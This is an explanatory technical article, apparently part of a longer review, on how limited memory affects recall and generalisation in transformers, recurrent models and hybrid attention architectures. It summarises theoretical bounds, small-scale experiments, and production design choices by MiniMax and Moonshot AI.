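A model with room to store everything may never learn the patterns in what it stores. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, tested this with images of handwritten digits. A model reads a list of pixels in random order, each with its row, column and colour, and has to report the colours of some of them. The training questions cover only pixels in the list, so the model can answer them all by copying. The test questions also cover pixels left out of the list, which the model can get right only by working out the shape of the digit.

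The researchers compared a transformer with RWKV-7, a model with a fixed-size state. Each had 1.08 million parameters. The scores average the accuracy on ink and the accuracy on background, so a model that always answers "background" scores 0.50.

| Pixels | RWKV-7 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| In the list | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hidden | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Hidden, in handwritten letters never seen in training | 0.80 | 0.50 |

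The transformer copied perfectly but learned nothing about digits. RWKV-7 copied slightly less well but could fill in the hidden pixels. Its score on those pixels fell to 0.64 when the listed pixels came from a different digit with a similar amount of ink, so it wasn't just drawing an average digit. An average digit scores 0.74 on letters, so the gain there is smaller.

Park and Yang then varied the size of the memory. The models received a hint about which point the question would concern, then read 192 points of a blurred letter on a grid. When the hint was vague, an RWKV-7 with only 256 numbers in its state reconstructed the letters well enough for a separate classifier to recognise 97 per cent of them. With a precise hint during training, the classifier recognised 11 per cent, because the model could answer the question by storing just the points near the hint.

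A transformer also did better with less memory. Its error on unseen points was 0.73 when it could keep only 288 tokens, compared with 1.63 with full attention. The error rose again when it could keep far fewer tokens. The benefit therefore comes from limited memory and not from recurrence itself.

Park and Yang describe this as a proof of concept with small models, and the training task favours the result. A transformer could probably learn to complete digits if it were trained on questions about hidden pixels. The effect may matter most where nobody knows in advance which patterns will be useful. The data must also contain patterns, since limiting the memory gave no benefit when the researchers replaced the values in another task with random noise.

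### Memory and speed in use

The digit experiment also shows how much memory a fixed state saves. RWKV-7's state held 9,216 numbers. When the list contained the whole image, the transformer's KV cache grew to 3.2 million numbers, about 350 times as many, even though the list was only about 3,100 tokens long. With the 340-million-parameter language models described earlier, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the caches of nine 100,000-token conversations or the states of about 15,000 such conversations.

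The fixed-state model saves much less time on short texts, because most of the arithmetic in both kinds of model is multiplication by their weights. In addition, each time these models generate a token, the transformer does about 41,000 multiplications per stored token, while the fixed-state model does about 5 million to read and update its state, regardless of the text's length.

| Tokens already in the text | Multiplications per new token, transformer | Multiplications per new token, fixed-state model | Ratio |
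|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 381 million | 345 million | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 750 million | 345 million | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 billion | 345 million | 13 |

Actual speedups also depend on how fast the hardware can move data, so they can be much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic, as they were for MiniMax's sparse attention.

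## Do a few full-attention layers restore what was lost?

A hybrid model uses full attention in some layers and a method that needs less computation in the rest, such as linear attention, a state-space model or a sliding window. In the 20-layer model from the opening example, the KV cache is 8.2 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. If only every fourth layer uses full attention, the cache shrinks to about 2 gigabytes. It still grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of that length. Neither the Index bound nor the time bound for finding the closest pair therefore proves that such a model must fail.

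Hybrids recover most of the ability to look up single facts, but they have more trouble with chains of lookups that a model must complete before it writes its next token.

### One attention layer and a chain of thought

In the most hopeful result, Wen and colleagues put a single transformer layer on top of a small recurrent network and proved that, with a chain of thought, this hybrid can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. The recurrent part needs a state of only about $\log n$ bits for a text of length $n$.

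The proof reuses their simulation of a Turing machine but replaces the search tool with the attention layer. The layer can find the latest note about a tape cell because its KV cache keeps the prompt and all the notes. In the 20-layer example, one layer's cache takes about 410 megabytes for 100,000 tokens.

A constant-size version of the hybrid can solve Index, associative recall, n-gram lookup and counting without a chain of thought. It can also check whether a graph is a tree if it writes a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to $n \log n$.

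In experiments on trees, Mamba with one added transformer layer did about as well as a transformer. Wen and colleagues also used HotpotQA to test a hybrid with only four attention layers, distilled from Phi-1.5. When the paragraphs came in random order, the hybrid did much better than the pure Mamba model distilled from the same transformer.

The general theorem depends on the written steps. Without them, the model must do all its lookups in one pass through its layers.

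### Chains of lookups in one pass

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how many lookups a model can do in one pass. It uses the chain of lookups from Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem, where each lookup after the first needs another piece of the question, as in "Where did Ines's father live in 1850?"

Their hybrid has $L-1$ full-attention layers, each followed by $2^{3L^2}$ layers of linear attention. With $H$ heads of $d$ dimensions, $p$-bit numbers and a prompt of $n$ tokens, it cannot follow a chain of $L$ such lookups if

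$$Hdp \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L-2}}.$$

For $L = 2$, this covers a network with one full-attention layer and 4,096 linear ones. By Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem, $L$ layers of full attention also fail on long enough prompts, while $L+1$ are enough. The two theorems leave open whether adding linear layers would help a network with exactly $L$ full-attention layers.

The proof again gives each table to a different player. To simulate a linear layer, each player only has to pass the layer's state to the next, which takes $Hd(d+1)p$ bits per message regardless of table length. If the tables are long enough, even thousands of these messages carry too little information to replace a full-attention layer.

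The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any real one. For $L = 2$ the exponent is 1/1024, so even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the prompt would need at least $2^{1024}$ tokens.

The constructions are more useful for judging real models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists 54 Mamba-2 layers and 10 attention layers for the 56-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. In principle, its ten attention layers could do nine lookups of this kind in sequence. If each position can find its next hop in advance, pointer doubling would raise that to as many as 511, though training may not find either solution.

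### A square-root bound for a single block

*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves a much stronger bound for a smaller unit, a block with one full-attention layer and recurrent layers before and after it. The task is ordinary function composition, and the input gives the table for the last lookup first and the starting key at the end. To compose two functions on tables of $n$ rows, the product of the block's width, precision and number of layers must be at least of order $\sqrt n$.

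The proof involves three people who must find $f(g(x))$. Each can see two of the three inputs:

1. Kim knows both tables but not the key $x$. She runs the recurrent layers over the tables and sends their states at the end of table $f$ and just before the key.
2. Gita knows $f$ and $x$ but not $g$. From Kim's states, she works out the attention query at the key. She then adds up what the rows of $f$ contribute to the attention output, which is one partial sum and one normalising number per head, and sends these on.
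3. Femi knows $g$ and $x$ but not $f$. She starts from Kim's states, adds the contribution of the rows of $g$, runs the remaining layers and reads off the answer.

A classical theorem about such games shows that if each player sends one message in this order, the messages must total at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits. The block's states must therefore be at least that large.

The paper's formula for the block's size counts only the recurrent layers after the attention layer, but it should also count those before it, because Kim must send their states too. Otherwise a block could get around the bound with $2n$ tiny recurrent layers before the attention layer, each storing one row of a table.

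Even with that correction, the bound applies only to enormous tables. One layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear-attention models has a state of about 2.1 million bits. Ignoring constant factors, $\sqrt n$ reaches that size only at about 4.4 trillion rows. Real hybrids also stack many blocks.

The theorem also covers a newer kind of hybrid, in which the layers after the attention layer can read its KV cache. Designs such as HySparse let these layers read the $\kappa$ entries that scored highest in the full-attention layer, so they don't need a new search. But at the last token, those scores come from a query that the model forms before it has computed $g(x)$. The bound is therefore still of order $\sqrt n$, with $\kappa$ added to the number of layers.

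### Following links from one token to the next

To remove this obstacle, Eitan and colleagues' *Multi-Hop Retrieval Attention* (MuRA) lets a token in the later layers read the entries it scored highest, the entries those tokens scored highest, and so on, for a fixed number of hops.

In the earlier example, $g$ maps key 3 to 8 and $f$ maps 8 to 5. The text gives $f$, then $g$, then the key:

1. In the full-attention layer, row 3 of $g$, which contains the value 8, gives its highest score to row 8 of $f$. The key token at the end gives its highest score to row 3 of $g$.
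2. The model stores these links. From the key token, one hop reaches row 3 of $g$ and two hops reach row 8 of $f$.
3. A later layer averages the cached values of the key token and the two rows it reached. Only the rows of $f$ have a nonzero value, so the average is 5/3. Multiplying by 3 gives the answer, 5.

One such block with $m$ hops can compose $m$ functions, for any fixed $m$. Its width doesn't depend on the size of the tables, and its precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. But composing $m+1$ functions with $m$ hops requires a size at least on the order of $n^{1/(m+1)}$.

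As in pointer doubling, the model has to find each table entry's successor before it reads the question, so the method doesn't work the same way when a later lookup needs another piece of the question.

Eitan and colleagues tested blocks with one full-attention layer, four cheaper layers and a width of 16. The text contained five tables with 25 to 30 entries each. At each table entry, the models learned to predict the results of following that entry's chain for up to four lookups. The results table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, where guessing would score about 4 per cent.

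| Type of the four cheaper layers | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 100.0 | 57.8 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 82.1 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| Sliding window of 32 tokens | 100.0 | 85.2 | 59.9 | 3.7 |
| MuRA, 1 hop | 83.1 | 44.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| MuRA, 2 hops | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| MuRA, 3 hops | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 27.8 |
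| MuRA, 4 hops | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All the MuRA versions could read about 32 entries per token, so the improvement came from the number of hops rather than from reading more entries.

The square-root bound can't explain why the other blocks failed, because $\sqrt{30}$ is less than 6 and even these small blocks are much larger than that. Training was probably part of the problem. Gated DeltaNet averaged only 82 per cent on a single lookup, with a spread of 31 points between runs, although one full-attention layer is enough for that task. The experiment therefore shows that links make chains easier to learn in very small networks, but not how much they would help a language model.

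### Who builds the query and who looks up the answer

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that a hybrid's linear layers are essential to recall, even if its attention layers do the lookups. It studied Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which has Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers out of 40. The models read eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then a question about one of the keys.

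Zeng and colleagues first cut the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model off after each of its 32 layers in turn. Its recall was no better than guessing until they included layer 19, a full-attention layer, and then jumped to two thirds of the full model's score. They call such a layer a *reader*.

The three linear layers just before the reader determine which pair it reads. The researchers tested this using two prompts with the same pairs but different questions. When they copied these layers' outputs at the last token from the first prompt into the second, the model answered the first prompt's question 99 per cent of the time. Copying the layers' recurrent state worked just as often, but copying their input at the last token never worked. So the state carries the information about which key the question names.

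The researchers then computed the reader's query and keys separately. The reader picked the right pair only about half the time when they computed the query without these linear layers, but it always picked the right pair when they left the layers out only for the keys. The linear layers therefore build the query that full attention uses for the lookup.

This arrangement appears in both model families. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with those of the Qwen model, using linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Granite's recall was zero when these layers were removed and 94 per cent when the Qwen layers took their place. The reverse swap worked less well, perhaps because Granite's computation is spread over two groups of linear layers with an attention layer between them.

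Larger models often have several ways to retrieve the answer. Removing the query-building layers left recall at 92 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter one, but reduced it to 6 per cent in the smallest. In the 9-billion-parameter model, later attention layers still retrieved the right pair.

Recall also depended on the first group of linear layers, but for a simpler reason. Removing the group reduced recall to almost zero, but replacing it with a fixed linear transformation of each token restored recall completely, so the group's memory isn't needed for this task. However, the replacement raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

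These tests used only eight short pairs, which the intact models recalled almost perfectly, so the results show how a successful lookup works but not why hybrids fail on harder ones. Not every hybrid uses its linear layers this way. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) cites a study by Benfeghoul and others, who found that some transformers converted into hybrids largely bypass their linear layers and rely on sliding-window attention.

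### How many attention layers are enough?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to answer this question. They combined each of six kinds of linear layer with different shares of full attention, from none to one layer in four, in models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

The share of full-attention layers hardly affected scores on ordinary language benchmarks. But on RULER, the 1.3-billion-parameter models scored between about 0.10 and 0.35 without full attention, compared with 0.42 for a transformer. Scores rose with more full-attention layers, and most designs came close to the transformer or beat it when one layer in four used full attention.

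The kind of linear layer mattered too. Gated DeltaNet was the best design without full attention, but HGRN-2, a gated recurrent design, matched or beat it in hybrids. RetNet, which shrinks its whole state by the same fixed factor at every token, had almost no recall even with full-attention layers. The researchers trained with contexts of only 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show whether one full-attention layer in four is enough at 100,000 tokens.

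A model builder can also start with a trained transformer and choose which attention layers to keep. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) replace each attention layer of a Qwen3 model in turn with a recurrent one. They keep attention in the quarter of layers where this replacement hurts recall most relative to its effect on common-sense reasoning. The conversion needs only 2.3 billion tokens of training, less than 0.01 per cent of what the original model used.

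The converted models reportedly perform about as well as the originals. At a million tokens, the original 1.7-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on the graphics processor used, while the hybrid could still run.

### Hybrids whose attention has a window

Some hybrids use sliding-window attention instead of full attention. Their total memory is fixed, so the Index bound applies to them, but they can still beat pure models of the same size.

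Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, prove this for a task called *selective copying*. The text contains number tokens, and the most recent one tells the model how far back to look for its answer. Take this text:

a b #3 c d e

The model has to return "c", the third token from the end. A Mamba layer can carry the latest number forward, however long ago it appeared. An attention layer can then use that number to find the right token within a short window. Zeng and colleagues found the same division of labour in trained models.

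A pure state-space model has to remember every token that the number might point to. A pure sliding-window transformer needs windows that together reach back to the number, which may be anywhere in the text.

In the experiments, a hybrid with about 2,000 parameters learned the task perfectly, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Putting the attention layer before the Mamba layer removed the advantage, as one would expect if the Mamba layer has to prepare the query.

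The comparison would favour hybrids less if the transformers used full attention, which could read the number directly. On a harder task with larger models, the hybrid usually did best, but the pure state-space model beat it when the training data closely suited the state-space model. In that setting, the state-space model scored 86 per cent, the hybrid 80 and the transformer 61.

Order mattered in language models as well. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 designs with the same data and settings, using attention windows of about 2,000 tokens. Hybrids consistently did better than pure models, and hybrids with Mamba before attention did better overall than those with attention first. The attention-first hybrids were better at recall from short texts, most of which fit inside the window.

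Lee and colleagues also found that, across their models, language-modelling performance had a correlation of 0.81 with common-sense reasoning but only 0.54 with recall. A laboratory that relies on the usual benchmarks could therefore choose a design with poor recall without noticing.

### MiniMax's tests at production scale

MiniMax had this problem with multi-hop reasoning. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 alternated full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. During development, the hybrids seemed to match full attention on standard tests, including the long-context benchmark LongBench. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) reports that at a larger scale they were clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning. The company then designed substitute tests for this weakness, but found that they didn't reliably predict how a model would perform in use.

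While designing M2, a later model, MiniMax tried replacing some full-attention layers with sliding-window ones. It varied the mix of layers and the positional encoding, and continued pretraining the variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Every variant was worse than full attention at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. These are the published scores before fine-tuning:

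| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Finding several requested facts, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding several requested facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
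| Translating from Kalamang into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating from English into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Kalamang has very few speakers, so a model can't do well by relying on its training. It has to learn the language from a grammar book and other material in the prompt, which tests how well it combines information from a long text.

The two designs performed equally well on general knowledge and mathematics, and a laboratory that tested only these skills, or only contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, could easily have chosen the hybrid. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid lost three times as many points on counting common words as on finding facts. This fits the view that a few full-attention layers are enough for picking out single items but work less well for combining evidence from the whole text.

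After fine-tuning, results on agent tasks were mixed. Full attention led 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecoms help desk. The hybrid led 67.5 to 62.3 on a simulated shop and 63.0 to 58.0 on a search test. MiniMax gives no error margins, and some differences are tiny. The 1.9-point gap on a 103-task subset of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, amounts to two tasks. MiniMax concludes that the hybrid falls behind mainly on tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of context.

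MiniMax chose full attention for all 62 layers of M2. It cites quality and practical problems with linear and sparse attention, such as poor support for reusing stored computation when many prompts start with the same text. Its later model M3 uses top-k sparse attention in most layers instead of returning to the earlier hybrid designs.

### Laboratories that chose hybrids

By contrast, *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI) reports that a hybrid built on Kimi Delta Attention outperforms full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

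The two companies tested different hybrids. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat Lightning Attention as the same mechanism as RetNet, which kept almost no recall in their hybrids. They put MiniMax's models at six or seven linear layers per full-attention layer, while most of their own hybrids caught up with a transformer at three to one. Kimi Delta Attention, by contrast, combines the delta rule with learned forget gates. A weak linear layer and too few full-attention layers may therefore explain part of MiniMax's trouble. This doesn't explain the sliding-window results, because those hybrids had no linear attention.

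*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, three quarters of K3's attention layers are linear, and each head in them keeps a 128 × 128 matrix. The matrix is the same size as in Lindqvist and Orvieto's small models, but K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Only the remaining quarter of the layers keep a cache that grows with the text.

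Eitan and colleagues also list NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OLMo Hybrid as prominent hybrids. They note that Merrill and others, in their work on OLMo Hybrid, prove that combining attention with recurrence can do more than either alone. This fits the results on state tracking, where a suitable recurrent layer can follow updates that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't.

The success of these models shows that hybrids can compete at the largest scales, but not how much their linear layers helped or hurt. K3's scores, for example, also depend on its 2.8 trillion parameters, data and later training. Measuring the effect of the linear layers requires a second model that differs only in its attention layers, as in MiniMax's experiments, and tests on long texts that require several dependent lookups.
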